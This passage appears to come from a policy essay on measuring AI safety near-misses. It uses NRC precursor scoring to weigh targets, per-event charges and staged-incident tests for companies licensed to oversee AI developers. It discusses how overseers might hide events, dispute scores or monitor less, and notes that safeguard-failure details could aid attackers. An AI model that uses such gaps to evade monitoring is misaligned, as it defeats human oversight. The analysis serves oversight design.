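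Publishing the analyses lets outsiders check them. The NRC has a public database of every precursor since the program began, with links to the final reports. For AI, a detailed account of which safeguard failed could help future attackers, and companies may be less candid if they expect competitors and lawyers to read their reports. A partial solution is to publish the score and a summary and give the rest to a smaller group. The NRC withholds classified details from its reports on abnormal occurrences but makes them available to Congress under security arrangements.

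Fixed scoring rules, like the weights in the ERCS, leave less room for bargaining over individual events, but any mistakes in the rules stay in place too. For example, the ERCS gives full credit to a warning system that was still working, whether it is excellent or barely adequate, so a company judged by its total would have little reason to buy a better one.

If the rules or models change, analysts can rescore old events with the new ones. Rescoring all 74 precursors from the last decade would be a lot of work, but rescoring the largest two would cover about 65% of the weighted total. Analysts would also need to rescore a random sample of the events they had dismissed, because an event that the old model put below the threshold might score much higher in the new one.

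Publishing the count beside the weighted total takes almost no extra work. When the count falls and the weighted total rises, as at the invented airline in February, readers can see that a few severe events caused the rise. But a company or regulator can then advertise whichever number looks better, so it helps to choose in advance which number to use for each question.

### Should an AI overseer have a target?

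Suppose a government licenses private companies to oversee AI developers and renews their licences based on results. It could set each company a limit on the weighted total of near-misses at the developers it oversees. It could also set such a limit for a public AI regulator.

Supporters can argue that without a measure of danger, overseers may be judged on speed and resource use instead. The NRC's three performance indicators for licensing work on operating reactors all concern time or resources. In fiscal 2025 it finished 99% of its safety evaluations on schedule and 98% of its reviews within its resource estimates. An agency could achieve both results by approving everything. A private overseer would have an even stronger reason to be quick and lenient if developers could choose their overseer. Waiting for catastrophes to reveal the bad overseers would be unacceptable, and a target based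 on the number of reports would encourage everyone to report less.

A weighted total avoids most of that last problem. If the government charged the overseer $1 billion multiplied by each event's score, a thousand mild events at 10⁻⁶ would cost $1 million altogether, so the overseer would have little reason to hide them. A single close call at 10⁻¹ would cost $100 million, which would give the overseer good reason to concentrate on preventing close calls. This works even if nobody can detect a trend, because the incentive comes from the expected charge. Chance would make the bills erratic, but the overseer could insure itself against that, and the insurer would want to inspect its work.

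Opponents can answer that people have the most reason to hide or dispute the events with the greatest weight. In the examples from 2026, crediting one more barrier cut a score tenfold, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the barrier would have held. With the charge above, winning that argument would save the overseer $90 million. The overseer and the developer would also hold most of the evidence, and the easiest way to reduce the total might be to monitor less.

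Limits on the total would also reward luck. Suppose one overseer's developers average one serious close call every five years and another's average two. Over a five-year licence, the more dangerous overseer would have no more close calls than the safer one about 39% of the time. The government couldn't just wait for more data, because AI models and their safeguards change within months, and the rates from one licence period may be of little use for predicting those in the next.

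The proportional charge deals fairly well with luck but not with concealment. If investigators would discover a hidden close call only one time in five, the penalty for hiding it has to exceed $500 million before reporting it is cheaper. Many oversight companies couldn't pay that, and because a company can't lose more than it owns, raising the penalty beyond that amount doesn't deter it further.

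A government would do better to judge an overseer on work it can test often. It could plant 40 staged incidents a year at the developers and count how many the overseer finds. Within a year, an overseer that tends to find 90% of them would almost always have found more than one that tends to find 70%. The government could also have outside analysts rescore a sample of the overseer's real events, and reserve the weighted total for choosing which events to investigate.
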